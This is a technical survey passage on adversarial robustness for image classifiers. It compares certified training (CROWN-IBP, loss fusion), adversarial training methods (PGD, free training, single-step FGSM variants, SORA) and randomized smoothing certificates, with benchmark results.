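Full CROWN computes the ranges l and u with backward passes instead of IBP. It treats each layer in turn as if it were the output and runs a separate pass from there. The resulting ranges are tighter, but they take a great deal of computation.

Take a network with L layers of n neurons each and n_L classes. An ordinary forward pass takes about L·n² multiplications per image. A backward pass has to carry one row of coefficients for every quantity it bounds. At the output there are only n_L of these, so the pass costs L·n²·n_L. At a middle layer there are n of them, and there are L layers to bound. The totals are

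- full CROWN: O(L·n²·(L·n + n_L))
- CROWN-IBP: O(L·n²·n_L)

For a network with seven layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, L·n + n_L is 7,010, while n_L is 10. Full CROWN therefore needs about 700 times as much computation as CROWN-IBP, ignoring constant factors.

Graphics processors handle convolutional layers quickly because each layer applies the same small filter all over the image. Full CROWN has to multiply the matrices of neighbouring convolutional layers together, and these processors have no efficient operation for that. CROWN-IBP starts from the small final layer, so it can pass that layer's few rows back through each convolution with a standard operation.

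Zhang and colleagues timed complete training runs on a single graphics processor. For a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, IBP took 23 minutes and CROWN-IBP took 69 minutes. The convex adversarial polytope, an older linear-relaxation method equivalent to Fast-Lin, took 14 hours, even with a random approximation to speed it up. On one MNIST network, the three methods took 17 minutes, 61 minutes and 45 hours respectively.

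CROWN-IBP was usually 1.5 to 3.5 times slower than IBP. This is below the tenfold upper limit that the complexity formula suggests for ten classes, because training needs the backward pass only while ε is increasing, and that pass also makes better use of the processor. The largest CIFAR-10 network took 25 hours on four processors, compared with 11 hours for IBP.

### Loss fusion

Once the middle layers take little compute, the number of classes becomes the bottleneck. Each rival class has its own margin, and each margin needs its own row of coefficients because the signs in that row determine the choice between upper and lower lines. The memory for the backward pass therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes, which is manageable for ten classes but harder for the 200 in Tiny ImageNet or the 1,000 in ImageNet.

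Xu and colleagues removed this dependence with a technique they call loss fusion. Training doesn't need the individual margins, only an upper bound on the loss, which is a single number. For cross-entropy, the loss is log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(−m_j)

and the sum runs over the rival classes. Loss fusion treats S as the network's output and bounds it directly. The exponential curves upwards, so over any range of m_j it lies below the straight line joining its two ends. Adding these lines together gives one linear function of all the margins, and a single row of coefficients can carry it back to the input. The cost falls from O(L·n²·n_L) to O(L·n²), the same order as an ordinary forward pass.

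The lines for the exponentials need a range for each margin, which comes from IBP. Xu and colleagues proved that the fused bound on the loss is at least as tight as the IBP bound, which puts the lower ends of the same ranges directly into the loss formula. But the fused bound can be looser than one computed with a separate backward pass for each margin.

The two-input network shows both effects. IBP bounds m between −0.25 and 2.75. The line above exp(−m) over that range starts at 1.28 and falls by about 0.41 for each unit of m. The backward pass gives m ≥ 0.25, so S is at most 1 + 1.28 − 0.41 × 0.5, or about 2.08, and the loss is at most 0.73. This is tighter than IBP's bound of 0.83 but looser than the 0.58 obtained by putting m ≥ 0.25 directly into the formula. Loss fusion would be a poor choice here because it saves no computation when there is only one rival class. Kaulen and colleagues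 also ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 in 2026, because the results were generally better.

The separate passes are infeasible when there are many classes. The next table gives the time per epoch and memory use that Xu and colleagues reported on four graphics processors. DenseNet and WideResNet are large standard image classifiers.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP, separate margins | CROWN-IBP, fused loss |
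|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22 s, 6.6 GB | 54 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 91 s, 27.5 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |

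The fused version takes about 1.5 times as long as IBP. The gain in robustness on the larger datasets was small. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the WideResNet certified 15.9% of the test images, compared with 14.9% for the same network trained with IBP. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and the same radius, another WideResNet certified 8.7%. Gowal and colleagues' IBP network had certified 6.1%, but it had a different architecture, so the better bounds may not explain the whole difference.

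Xu and colleagues also automated the derivation of linear bounds, which earlier researchers had done by hand for each new type of network. Their software derives the bounds for any network built from supported operations, much as standard tools compute gradients.

### Mixing the two bounds during training

CROWN-IBP trains on the loss

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss at the margins (1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP)

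The weight κ has the same role as in IBP. The new weight β mixes the two lower bounds on each margin. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the robust loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every β between 0 and 1. In the two-input example, β = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.25, β = 0.5 gives 0 and β = 0 gives −0.25.

Zhang and colleagues usually start with β = 1 and lower it steadily to 0 while ε increases. The CROWN-IBP bounds keep the loss in a sensible range until the network has adapted to interval bounds. They found that the average difference between the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds shrank almost to zero by the end of the schedule, so by then IBP gives nearly the same bounds with less computation.

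Zhang and colleagues had a second reason for dropping the linear bounds, which seem to limit the network when ε is large. They trained a small MNIST network with the convex adversarial polytope while ε rose from 0 to 0.3. The weights in the second layer didn't grow, and at about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error did not rise significantly. Based on only a few training runs, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the linear relaxation pushes the network to tighten its bounds simply by shrinking all its weights, which leaves it less able to tell the classes apart.

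At small radii, the same pressure can help. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1, and it clearly overfit, with a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%, close to the 3.67% of the best network trained with the convex adversarial polytope, a method that needs no such penalty.

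For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear relaxation had already done better than IBP, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout. They chose between the two settings from these earlier results and did not tune β further. A much wider search by Kaulen and colleagues supports this choice, as it also favoured a high final β at 2/255 and one near zero at 8/255.

### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues trained Gowal and colleagues' large network with both methods, using three schedules for κ. The table gives error percentages for each method's run with the lowest verified error. The last column gives Gowal and colleagues' published figures, certified with IBP bounds.

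| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | IBP: clean error | IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: clean error | CROWN-IBP: verified error | Published IBP: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.75 | 1.17 | 2.24 | 2.92 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 2.12 | 4.75 | 1.82 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12 | 8.47 | 1.82 | 7.02 | 8.21 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74 | 14.80 | 2.17 | 12.06 | 15.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22 | 55.19 | 28.48 | 46.03 | 55.88 |
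| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43 | 70.81 | 54.02 | 66.94 | 68.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97 | 78.12 | 66.06 | 76.80 | none |

CROWN-IBP had the lower verified error in every row and the lower clean error in every row but the first. These were the best certified results at the time. The gains on MNIST ranged from half a point to three points.

The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where verified error fell from the published 55.88% to 46.03%. Part of this gain comes from the verifier, since a complete verifier had already lowered the error of Gowal and colleagues' network to 50.0%. The CROWN-IBP network still has an advantage of at least four points. The convex adversarial polytope, an older linear-relaxation method, had already reached 46.11%. CROWN-IBP matched that result with three points less clean error and far less computation.

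At 8/255 the published baseline of 68.44% is misleading, because it comes from a network that Gowal and colleagues trained partly with PGD. They report that without the PGD loss term, the verified error was 73.52% with IBP bounds, or 72.91% with more exact verification. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask readers to compare their 66.94% with 73.52%, an improvement of 6.6 points instead of 1.5.

The comparison within their own experiments is even fairer. Their slightly different training schedule alone improved IBP by about a point, and they also tried other settings of κ. Their best IBP network had a verified error of 70.81%, so the tighter bounds lowered the error by about four points. Little of the remaining error was due to the verifier, since PGD attacks caused errors on 65.42% of the test images.

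Training with κ = 0 throughout, which leaves out the clean loss, gave the best verified error at 8/255. Ending with κ = 0.5 cut the clean error from 54.0% to 45.5% but raised the verified error to 69.6%. When Zhang and colleagues varied κ more finely, CROWN-IBP gave a better trade-off between clean and verified error than IBP across the range. At a verified error of 70%, its clean error was roughly 45%, compared with 55% for IBP.

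Xu and colleagues later lowered the verified error at 8/255 to 66.62%, using loss fusion and a seven-layer network with batch normalisation. The same network trained with IBP reached 69.56%. Three larger architectures did slightly worse than the seven-layer one, with verified errors between 67.6% and 68.3%.

### Stability across architectures

A single large network could have suited one method better than another, so Zhang and colleagues trained many smaller ones, with 18 architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, and compared the best, median and worst verified errors. They also varied the number of epochs over which ε increased, from 10 to 60 on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10, and repeated the comparison for three settings of κ.

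CROWN-IBP did better than IBP in nearly every setting, and the difference was often largest for the worst network. Ten small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.4 without a clean loss had a median verified error of 18.9% with IBP and 18.6% with CROWN-IBP, but the worst IBP network had an error of 37.4%, compared with 24.6% for the worst CROWN-IBP network. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with κ ending at 0.5, one IBP run failed almost completely, with a verified error of 97.9%, while the worst CROWN-IBP run reached 76.7%. IBP had the most trouble when ε increased quickly and the loss contained no clean term.

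Zhang and colleagues also trained ten of the MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP. The standard deviation of the verified error was below one percentage point for every network and radius.

These results fit the explanation that tight bounds mainly help early in training. Later work by Shi and colleagues also supports it. Their best IBP run reached a verified error of 65.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lower than either CROWN-IBP result, so intervals were good enough at that radius once training had a stable start. The explanation does not account for the result at 2/255, where the linear bounds stayed in the loss until the end.

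## The case for training against attacks

Even with tighter bounds, the certified networks of 2019 to 2021 classified only about half of the unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for a radius of 8/255. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images in 2017 classified 87% of the unmodified images correctly. Supporters of adversarial training give up the proof in return for this higher accuracy. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter argue that the guarantees from certified methods fall short of the robustness that adversarial training achieves in practice.

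Supporters also point to its record under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of published defences in 2018, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, count adversarial training among the few that held up. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. In its late 2020 table, four newer defences had clean accuracies between 89% and 94% on CIFAR-10, but none kept more than 1.4% under attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.0%, compared with the 45.8% they had originally reported. Several years of better attacks had barely lowered its accuracy, though future attacks could lower it further.

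Adversarial training also works with almost any architecture, because it needs only gradients, which standard software computes. Certified training needs a valid bound for every operation. Mirman and colleagues trained much deeper networks with certificates, but these did worse than small ones. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) includes several kinds of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all trained for a radius of 4/255. VGG13, an early convolutional design, kept 23.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. A small vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and shares information among them, did 4.3 points better than a convolutional ResNet-50 of similar size.

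Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, but much less than interval training does. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, but 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Gowal and colleagues' IBP network lost 35 points on downscaled ImageNet images, at a radius of only 1/255.

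### From one attack step to many

The simplest attack used in training is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a linear function of the input. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change δ raises the loss by about

g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + … + gn·δn

In an ℓ∞ ball, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

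x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

On the two-input network from the earlier sections, FGSM finds the worst point in one step. If we take the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, as standard software does, the margin m rises with both inputs at (0.5, 0.5). FGSM therefore lowers both inputs by 0.5 and reaches (0, 0), where m equals its true minimum of 0.75.

It can fail when the loss curves. Suppose that t is the fraction of the permitted change along the FGSM direction, and that the margin is

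m = 1 − 4t + 8·ReLU(t − 0.5)

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and falling, so FGSM moves all the way to t = 1. The margin there is 1 again, so the attack fails, even though the network is wrong at t = 0.5, where the margin is −1.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient at x + δ), −ε, ε)

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. If a step takes a pixel outside the box, clipping moves it back to the edge. With steps of a quarter of the range, PGD reaches t = 0.5 on its second step. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. The attack usually starts from a random point in the box, and thorough evaluations repeat the attack from several random points.

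### Why K steps cost K + 1 times as much

Mądry and colleagues put PGD inside the ordinary training loop. For each minibatch, the small group of images that training processes together, the procedure is:

1. Start from a zero or random perturbation of each image.
2. Take K attack steps while keeping the weights fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and update the weights once.

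Danskin's theorem motivates updating the weights using the loss gradient at the point the attack finds. Under smoothness conditions, if that point is the worst in the ball, a small step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss. But PGD finds only an approximately worst point, and ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method works.

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. The weight update needs one more pair of passes. Ordinary training needs only that last pair, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation. Wong and colleagues' timings closely match this estimate. An epoch with seven attack steps took 105 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a method that uses a single pair of passes per minibatch.

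An eightfold increase in computation was manageable on CIFAR-10 but prohibitive on ImageNet for most researchers. Shafahi and colleagues cite an ImageNet network trained against 30-step attacks on 128 graphics processors, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training. Training against FGSM instead would only double the computation, but earlier networks trained that way had resisted FGSM and failed against PGD.

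### Two gradients from one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that training wastes some of its computation. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers to find the gradient for every weight. Carrying it one step further, to the input, also gives the gradient for every pixel. Standard adversarial training computes the two gradients in separate passes. Their "free" algorithm gets both from the same pass:

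1. Initialise the weights θ, and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take a minibatch and add δ to its images.
3. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
4. Move the weights against their gradient, to lower the loss.
5. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, to raise the loss, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same minibatch until it has had m passes.
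7. Take the next minibatch, and start it with the δ left over from the previous one.

The algorithm replays each minibatch m times because each backward pass allows only one attack step. This applies m successive steps to the same images, although the weights change between steps. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates constant, so with m = 8, 200 epochs become 25 passes through the dataset.

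These savings make the attack less accurate. The algorithm computes each change to δ with the old weights but uses it to attack the new ones. The first perturbation for each new minibatch was optimised for different images, so it serves mainly as an arbitrary starting point.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet. The adversarial accuracies below are for PGD-20 with 10 random restarts.

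| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of seven-step PGD training in a seventh of the time, with about one point less clean accuracy. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps caused few additional errors, leaving accuracy at 46.2%.

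Free training matched PGD training less closely on ImageNet at 4/255. A ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under a 100-step attack, after about 50 hours on a workstation with four GPUs. The same network trained with two PGD steps per update reached 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 3.46 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues closed much of the gap by using a larger network. Free training of a ResNet-152 gave 64.4% clean and 36.0% adversarial accuracy. It took 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, but less time than training the ResNet-50 with two-step PGD.

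### The price of a larger m

A larger m lets the attack develop over more steps but reduces the number of passes through the dataset. The network receives many updates in a row from the same few images and may forget what it learned from earlier ones. In the worst case that Shafahi and colleagues describe, all the informative images of one class fall in the first few minibatches, and the network is not trained on them again for most of a long epoch.

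To measure the effect of replay alone, they trained ordinary networks with repeated minibatches and no perturbations. Small values of m lowered clean accuracy slightly, and large values lowered it drastically. Even at m = 16, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above the 87.25% of the network trained with seven-step PGD. At the values of m that free training uses, replay therefore explains only part of the decline in the table, and the rest must come from training on stronger perturbations.

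Setting m too high hurts accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 8 to 10 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 62.1% to 59.3% and accuracy under a 100-step attack from 25.6% to 24.9%. The best value also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, robustness peaked at m = 4.

### A single step from a random start

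Wong and colleagues asked why free training worked when ordinary FGSM training had failed, even though both take full-size steps. They suspected the reason was that free training starts its attack on each new minibatch from the perturbation left over from the last one. That perturbation has little to do with the new images, so it probably helps because it starts the attack somewhere other than zero. A random starting point should then work just as well, without replaying minibatches.

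Their method draws δ uniformly from the box, takes one FGSM step of size α, clips the result and updates the weights. Each minibatch needs two backward passes, so an epoch takes twice as much compute as in ordinary training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts.

| Start of the attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
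|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

The difference between 0% and 44% is due entirely to the starting point. Increasing the step size from ε to 1.25ε helps a little more, because a step of size ε from a random start often stops short of the edge of the box, but doubling the step size to 2ε eliminates the robustness completely.

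Wong and colleagues combined this with two general techniques for fast training. A cyclic learning rate rises from zero to a maximum and falls back, so training needs fewer epochs, and half-precision arithmetic makes each epoch faster on suitable hardware. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% adversarial accuracy in six minutes on one graphics processor. Mądry and colleagues' original code took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

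Most of this speed-up comes from the two general techniques and the smaller network, not from the single-step attack. With the same techniques and network, seven-step PGD training and free training each reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so FGSM was less than three times as fast as PGD. PGD also reached a higher accuracy when trained for longer: 50.7% after 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% for FGSM after 12. The claim that one random-start step is as effective as PGD holds against the older published results, but not against PGD training with the same improvements.

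On ImageNet at 4/255, the fast method reached 30.2% adversarial accuracy in 12 hours, and free training reached 31.1% in 52 hours. Clean accuracy was 55.5% with the fast method and 60.4% with free training.

Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier to check whether training on FGSM, a weak attack, produces networks that are robust or only appear so. They tested small MNIST networks trained for a radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of the test images robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Their accuracies under PGD attack were 97.5% and 97.7%, which overstated robustness by at most one percentage point. The verifier was too slow to use at a radius of 0.3 or on networks for larger datasets, so the check does not extend to the CIFAR-10 results.

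### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0% results in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, accuracy under PGD collapses to zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Clean accuracy does not fall, so monitoring it does not reveal the collapse.

The one-input example shows how this can happen. FGSM training from a zero start evaluates the loss only at t = 1. Changing the weight of 8 to 9 would lower that loss by raising the margin at t = 1 from 1 to 1.5, which is higher than on the unmodified image. The network would stay just as vulnerable, because the margin at t = 0.5 would remain −1.

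Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a real network after the collapse. They trained the network on steps of 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of many sizes in both directions. Accuracy remained high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but fails against others along the same line.

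Wong and colleagues proposed that training examples need to cover the whole box. Both of their failed variants move essentially every pixel up or down by exactly ε, so training never includes the values in between. This cannot be the full explanation, because the free algorithm works without covering the box either. As Shafahi and colleagues state it, δ starts at zero and changes in steps of ε, so each pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or ε. Teymourian and colleagues emphasize varied sizes and directions, which better fits both the failed variants and the free algorithm.

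A simple remedy is to test the network with PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy collapses. This only partly fixed the two failed variants, which reached adversarial accuracies of 38.9% and 40.4% and clean accuracies near 71%. Later methods are designed to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM uses larger random noise and omits the clipping, while GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the box. A certified loss can also prevent the collapse.

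### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented in 2026, adjusts the step size during training. It uses the pixel gradient g at the random start and the pixel gradient g′ at the attacked image, both of which single-step training can already provide. Extending the weight update's backward pass to the input gives g′, as in free training.

The gradients at the two points are the same if the loss is linear between them, but point in different directions if it curves strongly. Teymourian and colleagues measure how well the gradients align by the cosine of the angle between them, which they call PertAlign. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

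To set the step size, SORA uses a related ratio:

r = (sign(g) · g′) / (|g1| + |g2| + … + |gn|)

This equals 1 when the gradient has not changed, and it falls as the loss curves over. The method keeps a running average v of r and chooses

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v))

When v is 1 or more, SORA uses the cap of 2ε. In the one-input example, a full step to t = 1 exactly reverses the gradient, so r = −1. If v settled at −1, α* would be 0.01, or about a third of ε when ε is 8/255. A step of that length from t = 0 reaches a margin of −0.28, so the attack finds the error that FGSM missed. SORA also draws a separate step for every colour channel of every pixel, uniformly between zero and α*, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed size. It uses each batch's estimate for the next batch, which avoids additional passes.

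On CIFAR-10 the formula gave the maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptation had little effect. It matters more on datasets where single-step training is fragile. Teymourian and colleagues compared methods at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | PathMNIST: clean (%) | PathMNIST: AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet-100: clean (%) | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack (%) |
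|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

AAER, a 2024 method, penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the originals. It comes within 1.4 points of SORA's adversarial accuracy on ImageNet-100 but fails almost completely on PathMNIST. Each method used one fixed configuration across all datasets, which could put the older methods at a disadvantage, but Teymourian and colleagues report that a search found no settings that made those methods work well on PathMNIST without making them much worse elsewhere. When they removed the adaptive step size from SORA, its accuracy under a ten-step attack on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

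### The best current results

The highest adversarial accuracies come from training that uses much more compute. The next table shows how accuracy under AutoAttack has improved, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Year | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 | 2017 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
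| CIFAR-10, top RobustBench entry, WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 2022 | 74.4 | 38.6 |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse Swin-L | 2024 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked the WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained the model on data that included 300 million synthetic images. A variant called MeanSparse adds, after training, an operation that suppresses small deviations of a feature from its average. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowered that to 73.1%.

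The ViT-L/2 is a large vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. They ran AutoAttack themselves, so their figure of 74.97% is less independent than a leaderboard entry. They trained the network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between its predictions for an image and for the attacked version. Each update used ten attack steps.

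In their experiments, a smaller transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, it kept 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, so other architectures may gain less from generated images. Architecture made little difference by itself, since the smaller transformer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and the best WideResNet of the time scored 71.1%. The larger transformer scored about one point higher after the same number of epochs, and training it for 10,000 epochs added nearly three more.

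On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.6% robust accuracy for a Swin-B transformer and claimed it was the best result at the time. The best RobustBench entry is now a larger Swin-L with MeanSparse, at 62.1%. Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no additional data, so synthetic images explain little of the progress. Larger networks probably explain more. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that they generally do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The 62.1% may be a few points too high, since the adapted attack also reduced MeanSparse's accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 42.3%. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so stronger ImageNet classifiers may exist outside it.

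More data and computation should continue to help on CIFAR-10, but the amounts needed rise rapidly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates from its scaling laws that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The same laws predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted.

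## The case for certifying a vote under random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, and the bounds used in certified training become harder to compute as networks grow. Randomized smoothing gives proofs without bounding any operation in the network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes. That class's share of the votes determines a radius within which no perturbation can change the result.

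Because the method treats the network as a black box, it can certify networks far too large for bound propagation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) point out that it only requires changes before the first layer and after the last, and that the noisy copies can run in parallel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019) applied it to a ResNet-50 on full-resolution ImageNet images. Their classifier got 67% of the clean test images right, and they certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network had reached only 16% clean accuracy, on smaller images.

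Randomized smoothing's guarantee is narrower than an interval certificate in some ways. It covers the vote, not the underlying network, and it holds only with high probability because the vote relies on a finite sample. It also applies to the ℓ2 norm, and converting it to ℓ∞ shrinks the radius sharply for large images.

### From differential privacy to smoothing

Call the original network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

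g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

The first certificates for this kind of classifier came from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database. It requires random noise in the published result, so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose that a noisy scoring function A satisfies

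P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^a · P(A(x + δ) ∈ S) + b

for every set of outputs S and every permitted perturbation δ, in both directions. The constants a and b shrink as the noise grows. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected score of each class obeys the same inequality. A perturbation can then lower the top class's expected score s1 to (s1 − b)/e^a at worst, and raise a rival's score s2 to e^a·s2 + b at most. The top class therefore stays on top if

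s1 > e^(2a)·s2 + (1 + e^a)·b

Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier with 299 × 299 pixel inputs. They put a small noisy autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, in front of the pre-trained classifier and then briefly fine-tuned the classifier. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and they certified 59% of the test images against ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09. These certificates came before the interval-trained ImageNet network, so that network was at most the first to be certified on ImageNet for the ℓ∞ norm.

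The privacy argument underestimates the radius. With noise of σ = 0.5 added directly to the image, and a vote of 90% for one class and 10% for another, the best choice of a and b gives a certified radius of about 0.2. Cohen and colleagues proved that the same vote guarantees a radius of 0.64, and that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger one.

### The smoothing theorem

Let pA be the probability that f chooses the top class on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

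r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, so the exact probabilities are not needed.

The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − pA. Using that value for pB simplifies the radius to

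r = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

With pA ≥ 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The simpler formula certifies nothing unless the top class has more than half of the vote. The full formula can certify a top class with less than half. For example, if the top class has 40% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the radius is 0.26 at the same noise level.

The theorem requires no assumption about f. It could have any number of layers and any activation functions, or even give random answers.

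### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof works by finding the base classifier f that would make the vote as fragile as possible. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. With two classes, we know only that f assigns at least a share pA of the first cloud to class A. The worst f would meet this condition while assigning as little as possible of the second cloud to A.

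The worst classifier gives label A to the points with the lowest ratio of second-cloud density to first-cloud density, until they make up a share pA of the first cloud. Points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second come first, because labelling them A adds a lot to A's known share and little to its share after the attack. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, proves that no other choice leaves A with a smaller share of the second cloud.

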